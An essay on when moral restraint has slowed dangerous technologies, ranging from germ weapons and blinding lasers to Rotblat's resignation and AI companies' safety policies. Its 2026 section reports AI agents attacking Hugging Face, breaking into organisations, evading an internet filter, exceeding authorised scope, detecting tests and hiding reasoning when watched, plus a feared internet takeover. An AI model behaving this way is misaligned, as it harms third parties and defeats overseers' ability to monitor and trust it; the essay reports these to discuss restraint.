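Supporters of restraint can point out that the United States went without these weapons for two decades while its rival secretly built the capacity to make thousands of tons of them, and that it suffered no loss that anyone has identified. The argument that a country must match its rival was wrong in this case, even though the rival was cheating. The main reason is probably that the United States had nuclear weapons, so the case is less reassuring for a country without such a substitute.

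Trager also thinks the ban was worth having despite the violation. Scientists cannot openly admit to working on germ weapons, and almost no government now claims to have them. He concedes that nobody can know how many countries would have built them without a ban. Doubts about compliance remain. According to the US State Department, nobody has ever verified that China dismantled its old programme (The Washington Times, 2025).

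For those who prefer steering a technology, the Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it can be to check compliance. Countries negotiated an inspection system for the convention from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft. The government doubted that inspections could verify compliance and feared they would expose its defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The same facilities can be used to make vaccines or weapons, so an inspector who learns enough to tell which one a company is making may also learn how it makes its products.

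### Lasers that blind

By the early 1990s, a laser small enough for one or two soldiers to carry could permanently blind people at long range. Such lasers were useful against gunners, pilots and anyone looking through binoculars, and rival armies were interested. A Chinese company was marketing a portable model, the ZM-87, in 1995, and the US Army was developing a laser that fitted on a rifle. American military lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding soldiers with lasers would be lawful.

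Sweden, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned since the 1980s against lasers designed to blind people permanently. They argued that blinding soldiers for life does little more to win a battle than injuring them temporarily. The Pentagon adopted a policy against these weapons in September 1995 and cancelled its rifle laser in October. That same month, a conference in Vienna agreed to a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, before any army had deployed them widely. The protocol took effect in 1998.

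The ban covers only the use and sale of lasers designed to blind people permanently, not their development, and it has no inspectors. It allows blindness as a side effect of other lasers, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors. They also kept dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily.

The competing explanation is that permanent blinding added little to what those lasers could already do. An army that started using such weapons would also have had to expect its own soldiers to come home blinded. The moral and military explanations are probably both correct, and they are hard to separate because part of the moral objection was that the weapon caused suffering out of proportion to its military use. Even so, the campaigners persuaded governments to give up the weapon when two countries had working or nearly working hardware. The ban seems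 to have held for thirty years, though an army could build such a weapon fairly quickly from parts it already has.

### Sweden's bomb

Most of the nuclear weapons programmes on Maas's list in Verfassungsblog ended without a bomb. Sweden's is one of the most useful examples because the country had the ability and a reason to continue. Within weeks of Hiroshima, its military asked scientists to study the atomic bomb. Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. It had its own uranium and was planning reactors that could also make plutonium. In 1954 the supreme commander of its armed forces publicly called for nuclear weapons to use against any Soviet invasion force.

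Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a nuclear bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first inclined towards it, while his foreign minister, Östen Undén, was against it. The party's women's organisation opposed the bomb in 1956 and became the core of a larger movement against it. Erlander postponed the decision to keep the party together. From the late 1950s the government officially funded only research into protection against nuclear weapons. Because calculating a bomb's effects on a city requires understanding how the bomb works, this research covered much of what a designer would need to know.

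During the delay, public opinion turned strongly against a Swedish bomb, and so did much of the military. Officers realised that a bomb programme would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. They also came to believe that the United States would probably help if the Soviet Union attacked, although Sweden was officially neutral. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, which put its nuclear materials under international inspection, and dismantled the remaining weapons research over the next few years.

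Cost and American protection might have been enough to end Sweden's nuclear weapons programme even without moral objections. But they became decisive only in the 1960s, and the military's case was strongest in the mid-1950s. Opposition within Erlander's party delayed the decision until the strategic case had weakened. Sweden still has no nuclear weapons, although since joining NATO in 2024 it has had the formal protection of other countries' weapons.

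### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

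In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to a year. They said they needed time to explain the benefits and let governments discuss the risks. They also had a strong interest in avoiding stricter rules. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had already finished their main experiments, and both published them in full during the pause. The pause mostly affected later experiments, and nobody outside the laboratories checked whether they kept to it.

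The US government went further in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories. Forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom, and workers may have inhaled anthrax. The government paused funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Twenty-one projects stopped, but officials later exempted ten because of their value to public health. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. The department reviewed only a handful over the next several years.

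A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. He also told them to end federal funding for dangerous work of this kind in China, Iran and countries with poor oversight, and to suspend it at home until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed that September without a new policy.

American rules work mainly through funding, so they reach foreign laboratories that take American grants, as Fouchier's did, but have much less hold over a company or government that pays for its own research. They were effective in a small field where one country provided much of the funding, but would be weak against a rival state that wanted the results. It is also hard to judge how strong the incentive to do these experiments was, because many critics thought they had little practical value, while researchers in the field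 thought they could help prevent a pandemic.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one yet. In December 2024, the journal *Science* published a warning from 38 scientists against doing so.

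They argued that immune systems, and the viruses that normally prey on bacteria, recognise their targets partly by shape. A mirror bacterium might escape them all and spread through people, animals and plants. It would have trouble finding food, since most nutrients would have the wrong shape, but some nutrients have no handedness and many bacteria can live on them. The scientists thought making one was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for it.

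Kate Adamala, one of the signatories, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where a ban should begin. Hardly anyone wants to ban mirror-image proteins and other single molecules, which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The difficult cases lie between single molecules and whole cells, especially the mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins. It would be valuable to chemists but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

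The appeal against making mirror bacteria is so far a good example of researchers acting early on a danger they can see from a technology's defining feature. It is a poor test of whether moral argument can stop a race, because no laboratory was close to making a mirror bacterium and no government is known to have wanted one. It would also be an odd weapon, since it could kill the attacker's own population and crops. No inspectors enforce the appeal, and its success may depend on how far chemists get with the useful intermediate steps.

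### AI Impacts' resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for restraint in civilian technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines when concern about harm to others can overcome a large incentive to pursue a technology. It collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. That definition excludes many of the cases that a defender of strategic necessity would dismiss, such as weapons abandoned because they endangered their owners.

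Researchers at AI Impacts found possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. The table gives the values from *Incentivized technologies not pursued* for the three cases that researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to early experiments |
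| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards that had little to gain from saying yes |

Geoengineering here mainly means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at $1–10 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the estimated benefit. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. A few respected scientists can apparently maintain or end such a norm. Opponents also argued that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, while blocking the small experiments that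 might have provided evidence.

Opposition to nuclear power slowed the technology's development as well as its use. New technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, so companies built fewer and learned less about building them cheaply. AI Impacts' summary of the project describes public support for the current safety rules as a grave mistake. If the summary is right, the case shows that moral concern can stop a technology even when stopping it is a mistake.

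In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The first such trial for a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by ordinary methods. AI Impacts points out that people will blame a board that approves medical research if somebody dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone will blame it for lives that a faster trial could have saved.

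This case most resembles a race, because companies and governments were competing to produce a vaccine first. A company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its approval and its reputation, so breaking the norm would not have helped it win. Regulators decided which vaccines could be sold, and no one has that kind of control over a race between two superpowers.

AI Impacts considers the biggest weakness of its analysis to be uncertainty about who could have gained. Society would have benefited from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. Any one decision-maker may therefore have resisted a far smaller temptation than the totals in the table suggest.

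The project also looked for cases where restraint seemed to have worked, so its three successes cannot show how often restraint works. To measure that, the project would also need cases that began the same way but ended with somebody giving in. Its list of cases still to study includes human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

### Where restraint held

Five features recur in the weapons and research cases. The table includes the Soviet germ programme for comparison, because restraint failed there.

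| Case | Low military value | Visible facilities | Few suppliers | Stigma | Action before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Soviet germ weapons | Probably | No | No | Mostly abroad | No |
| Blinding lasers | Fairly low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swedish bomb | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the 1960s | Yes |
| Flu experiments | Low | No | Yes | Some | No |
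| Mirror bacteria | Unclear | No | Yes | Growing | Yes |

These ratings are rough, and six hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule. They suggest that low military value is not enough to produce restraint, since the Americans and the Soviets had similar weapons and made opposite decisions. Stigma was present in every case where restraint held. In the Soviet Union the programme was secret and the press did not print the treaty's main prohibitions, so the public had little chance to object.

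Dual use makes each of these features less reliable. A technology with little military value may still have a large civilian market, and developing it for that market will also improve any weapon that could be made from it. Molecular genetics, for example, would have advanced even if the Soviet army had taken no interest in it.

Seeing a facility helps only if an observer can tell what it is for. Sweden's reactors could have produced electricity, plutonium or both. A large fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and Biopreparat devoted about 15 per cent of its work to real civilian projects as cover. AI Impacts sees the same difficulty with data centres, because one training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

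The number of suppliers tends to grow with civilian demand, and each supplier has a respectable reason to sell. According to CISSM, Russia negotiated in 1994 and 1995 to sell Iraq a complete factory to replace al-Hakam, a germ weapons plant that Iraq had presented as an animal feed plant. United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq at the time.

Stigma usually attaches to the purpose of a technology, and people who work on a dual-use technology can claim a more acceptable purpose. Nixon's order on biological weapons allowed offensive research for the sake of defence, and Soviet scientists could tell themselves that they were only responding to the Americans. A soldier who permanently blinds somebody with a laser rangefinder has not broken the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons if the blindness was a side effect.

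Banning a dual-use technology before deployment is difficult because it may already be in ordinary use by the time anyone proposes a ban, an example of Collingridge's dilemma. Scientists were able to speak out against mirror bacteria before anyone had any to sell. The taboo on geoengineering also worked while the field was small. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo could work for AI, where much research already exists and many people have built their careers.

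## Whether one scientist's or one company's refusal matters

A government that gives up a weapon can close its own laboratories, but a chemist who refuses to work in one will probably be replaced, and an AI company that holds back a model leaves customers for its competitors. People who do work they think harmful often excuse it by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. This excuse applies the third premise of the argument for strategic necessity, that refusing would not stop the rival, to a single person or firm.

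The excuse runs together three questions:

- Does refusing change what finally gets built?
- Does it change when?
- Are people answerable for what they do, even if refusing would have changed neither?

### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, a shortened version of a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to a contemporary without such scruples, who would push the research along faster.

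Utilitarians judge an action by its total effect on everyone's happiness, so Williams expected them to say that George should obviously take the job. His family would gain and the research would go a little more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong. In the longer extract that Warburton (2005) reprints in *Philosophy*, he traced the mistake to negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under that doctrine, how George should spend his life depends on the other man's enthusiasm for weapons. But opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. Williams argued that it is absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would increase total happiness. If he did, his actions would no longer come from his own convictions, and he would lose his integrity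 in the most literal sense.

Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. He paired George's case with that of Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen of twenty captives from a firing squad by shooting one himself, and thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. One obvious difference is that Jim's refusal would certainly lead to nineteen more deaths, while George's would only speed up some research.

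Williams also argued that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Jim could have prevented the killings, but the captain would still have chosen them. The same is usually true of a government in an arms race that says a rival has left it no choice.

### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought consequences should decide such questions, so he could not dismiss the excuse as easily as Williams did. But if it justifies the weapons chemist's work, it also justifies that of a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody will always take those jobs.

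Glover began by separating actions that make a small difference from actions that make none. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where each of a hundred villagers has a lunch of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch and clearly does harm. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the village has again lost all 10,000 beans. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it, here one hundredth, even if nobody could notice that share. He called this the principle of divisibility.

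The principle applies to many people who speed up a race slightly, such as one engineer among a thousand. It does not settle George's case, which is more like one in which a spare bandit is waiting to take every bean that a reluctant bandit leaves. The reluctant bandit's refusal would then leave the villagers just as hungry.

Glover didn't think it helped to answer this excuse, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone behaved that way. George can reply that the proper question is what would happen if every chemist took such a job when an equally able replacement was ready, and that nothing would change. Under a cruder version of the test, a state in a balance of terror might reason that every state ought to disarm, then disarm alone and be destroyed. Glover didn't doubt that this would be noble, but he wanted a rule that produced good results.

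Glover's own answer was that refusing has side effects. George could look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants are less likely to choose their work for its usefulness. A refusal on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Sometimes these effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, when each person who sells gives the next a reason to sell. Glover called this a spiral and warned that people can seldom predict where one will begin.

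George might instead take the job and work as slowly as he could without losing it. Talanker (2021), in *George the Chemist*, treats the dilemma as one about sabotage and whether preventing a disaster can justify deceit. Glover was wary of this plan because constant deceit in one part of a person's life tends to spread to the rest, and people who are disgusted with themselves may find it hard to go on behaving well.

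Glover admitted that the side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job, but a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Williams was more sceptical, because he thought that George was too obscure to set an example and that other people had probably made up their minds already. His objection to taking the job therefore has to hold even if nobody hears about the refusal.

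Their real disagreement is about what George should do if he has counted every side effect and still finds that refusing makes things worse. Glover thought that a person who refuses anyway keeps their own hands clean, but other people will probably suffer for it. He called this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live by it, and noted that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance had done good in Russia that nobody could calculate, but he didn't think that admiring someone's character meant agreeing with their decision.

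In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge argues that it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to do harm unless the harm is justified. This rule depends less on George's feelings about himself. It applies to a weapons researcher who never hurts anyone in the laboratory, no matter who else wanted the job. Forge would allow weapons research when a country faces an immediate threat of attack, but he warns that a design outlasts the emergency. Physicists worked out the implosion bomb because they feared Hitler, and their design later became part of the world's stock of thermonuclear weapons.

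### How easily an employer can find a replacement

Whether refusing changes anything depends on facts that people who use the excuse seldom check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that George would produce one unit of dangerous results a year and the keen rival 1.2. If the laboratory is certain to hire the rival, George's refusal adds 0.2 units a year. If the chance of hiring the rival is only 70 per cent, and the post otherwise stays empty, the expected output after a refusal is 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 units, which is less than George would produce. Refusing lowers the expected output whenever that chance is below 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 per cent.

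Refusing can also buy time. Suppose the rival is certain to take the job but arrives six months later. The laboratory falls behind where George would have taken it, and catches up three years after his refusal. The delay is useful if a treaty might be agreed within those three years. But if the weapon will take ten years to build, the keener rival will finish it sooner than George would have.

### Szilard's secret

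George could refuse by himself, but Leo Szilard's plan in 1939 needed every other physicist to join. Scientists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom, and a bomb would be possible only if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to suggest that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium turned out to release neutrons.

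That March, experiments in New York and Paris showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. *Nature* published his team's results on April 22. Two days later the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant told the German War Office that the latest nuclear physics would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an unbeatable advantage.

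One laboratory was enough to break the agreement, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But even if the Paris laboratory had kept its neutron results secret, German scientists might soon have found the same thing by making the measurements themselves.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes the physicists as torn between their tradition of open inquiry and the need to keep a deadly secret. Secrecy worked better in 1940. In February Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon. The editor, John Tate (1940), acknowledged it on February 14, and the journal held it back at Szilard's request. That spring Fermi's group found that pure graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons. The kind of reactor they wanted needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, so the finding was valuable to anyone who hoped to make plutonium. Szilard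 persuaded the group not to publish it.

In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project settled on heavy water, which was scarce. In the usual account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figures would have corrected, so by keeping those figures secret, Szilard may have denied Hitler a reactor.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) rejects most of this account. Physicists in both countries used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so none of their wartime measurements was reliable. The Americans succeeded because they could buy exceptionally pure petroleum coke to make their graphite. Bothe's graphite, from Siemens, contained more boron than any that Fermi tested. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, so the material really was unsuitable.

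If this is right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figures that purer graphite was worth having, but not how to get it. One German, Wilhelm Hanle, was already studying boron in carbon in 1941. Keeping the figures secret may have removed a reason to spend money on purification, and so delayed a German reactor. It probably did not prevent a German bomb, since by 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb would take too long.

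The policy of silence may have slowed the Germans, but it also alerted the Soviets. In June 1940 two associates of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium occasionally splits by itself. No American responded, and Herbert York later wrote that this helped to convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project. Szilard was pressing for an American bomb at the time and wanted to slow only the Germans, so he was not refusing to build one.

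### Rotblat's resignation and the July petition

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, did refuse. In a 1985 memoir quoted by Miller (2005), he wrote that he had joined because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never imagined that the Allies should use theirs, even against Germany.

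In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same memoir, Rotblat recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Russians, who were America's allies, were dying every day on the Eastern Front. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

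The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat easily showed that its details were false. The chief admitted that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his research notes disappeared on the train to New York and was never found.

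His resignation did not stop the bomb or, as far as anyone can tell, delay it. The first test took place less than seven months later. The security staff had also forbidden him to explain his decision, which kept it from influencing his colleagues. Glover thought this side effect could make a refusal matter.

Pablo, a reader who commented on Belfield's essay about false races, points out that Rotblat acted on information the other scientists had too. Rotblat gathered from conversations at the time and later that their most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The majority, he thought, had no scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.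 He does not list the belief that a replacement would have done the job anyway.

"Someone else would do it" would have been a poor excuse at Los Alamos. Weapons designers took years to train, so Groves could hardly have replaced fifty experienced physicists in the first half of 1945. One departure made no visible difference, but fifty might have delayed the bomb by months. On the principle of divisibility, each of the fifty would have deserved a share of the credit for that delay.

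Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, as Holdren records in *Retrospective*. If his refusal had large effects, they came decades later, and he could not have counted on them when he left. Forty years later, he was still not sure he would act differently if another such war began.

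Szilard stayed and tried to persuade the government. In June 1945 he, James Franck and several colleagues proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited, but the government ignored them. In July he circulated a petition at the Chicago laboratory, which he and 69 others signed. They asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. The final version is dated July 17, the day after the first test. Groves kept it from reaching the secretary of war's office until August 1, and Truman probably never saw it.

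By then the signatories had little work left to withhold, because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its part and the bomb existed. They could have bargained much harder in 1943, but most of them thought then that they were racing Hitler.

### Replaceability in company rules

AI companies have put the excuse into writing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets the safeguards that a dangerous model must have. Under one clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, sums up the clause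 as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out these conditions.

These conditions come close to Glover's test, since they depend on what OpenAI's own decision would add. But OpenAI would be applying the test while losing customers to the rival. A second unsafe system also usually adds some risk. Criminals who can already use one model to break into computers gain little from another that is just as good, but they do gain from one that is better or cheaper. Companies normally release a model because they hope it is better or cheaper than what already exists.

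Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In a footnote to the 2024 version of its policy, it said it might lower those safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

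The calculation behind this is sound. When the leading company pauses, it delays a new capability only until a rival reaches it. If the leader is eight weeks ahead, a four-week pause delays the capability by four weeks, but a twelve-week pause delays it by only eight, because the rival gets there first. A pause by the company in second place doesn't change the date, however long it lasts.

If every company followed this rule, however, it would fail when the race was closest. Three companies within two weeks of each other could each truthfully say they had no significant lead, so none would pause.

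The calculation also leaves out the risk of accidents, which grows with each company that takes it. Suppose three careless companies each have a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 14 per cent, and if one company stops, it falls to 10 per cent, even if that company was in last place. The excuse is much stronger for a harm that any one company can cause for everyone, such as making a skill widely available, than for a harm that each company risks separately.

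### The pauses of 2026

The companies held back in the summer and autumn of 2026, despite their looser rules. They took the first steps after OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

| Step | What came before it | How long it lasted |
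|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models and held back its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and concern about the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
| Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
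| OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | On September 20 an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI is confident of new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reports differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) cites the incident in the table, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to incidents over the summer. The Wall Street Journal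 made the shelving public in a report that Reuters relayed on September 28.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up by taking these steps. Rodriguez considers the August pause a large sacrifice, because every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win customers, investors and researchers. She expects pauses to set companies back further as AI does more of the research. Today a month's pause lets competitors gain about a month of progress. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, the same pause might let that competitor gain several months of progress at today's pace, though nobody knows whether research would speed up that much.

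The August pause was also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, and Rodriguez says the testers had told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

Rivals did not clearly follow. Anthropic paused after accidents of its own, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that OpenAI gave as the reason for its second pause. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, but initially restricted access. Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg also implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

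Glover saw nothing unfair in staying at home when one's party is sure to win an election, because nobody else has to do more. Someone who stops helping to push a car, however, makes it harder for the others. A company that takes a competitor's customers during a safety pause is more like the person who stops pushing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, notes that people who care about fairness would object to anyone who doesn't do a fair share, even if it burdens nobody.

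### Competition or restraint

A cynic can say that competition weakened the promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules before the difficult summer of 2026, and OpenAI released Astra despite the testers' doubts. Each pause also followed a failure of the company's own systems. A company whose agents break into other organisations has selfish reasons to stop, because it can expect investigations and lawsuits and because a model that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product.

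But competition alone doesn't easily explain the September pause. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, scored Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September, and Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. By that measure OpenAI stopped while it was behind, when a company that cared only about the race would have had the most reason to continue. It apparently decided that its own models were dangerous enough to justify stopping, whatever its rivals did. The pause is only a few weeks old, and a better test will be whether it survives another round of releases by competitors.

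An agreement among all the competitors would answer the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway, because it would bind them too. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. No Chinese company signed, and a company could have all three measures in place without delaying any model. The auditors could still be useful in an assurance game if they gave each company good evidence that the others were being careful. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton to head what he called a "Super Intelligence Force", but it is too early to say whether that will strengthen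 the accord.

Employees of these companies face George's choice more directly. In July 2026 some of them published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei gave his own appeal to slow down almost the same title. The order of events does not show that the letter persuaded him. Like the Chicago petition, the letter was a request, but the employees made it while the work was unfinished and their employers still needed them.

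AI researchers may not be needed for as long as Rotblat's colleagues were. Rodriguez reports that, by OpenAI's count, the company's agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a tenth of the researchers resigned and the agents carried on, the company would lose only 2.5 per cent of its working days. The true loss would be larger, because people still direct the agents and a few would be very hard to replace. But a threat to resign becomes less effective as the agents take over more of the work, so employees who plan to use it have a reason to act sooner than the scientists in Chicago did.

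## Whether one country can slow AI without losing its lead

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, so it does not show what would happen if American companies slowed down together and Chinese companies carried on. Amodei (2026) tried to answer this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had recently become convinced that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control them, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

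His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
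3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

Amodei argues that slowing down now to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would also give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI. He does not want companies to stop training models, and he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

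But he sets a limit on the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes at the head of her essay on China, he writes that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If those companies slowed by more than their lead, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He made a similar argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, where he imagined a two-year lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety, though he admitted that the idea might be futile.

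### Replies from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the proposal within days. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited by Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The columnist Aditya Sinha quotes him in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

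Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, because China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Amodei and the administration therefore disagree mainly about whether the United States can slow down without giving up its lead, and evidence can help answer that question.

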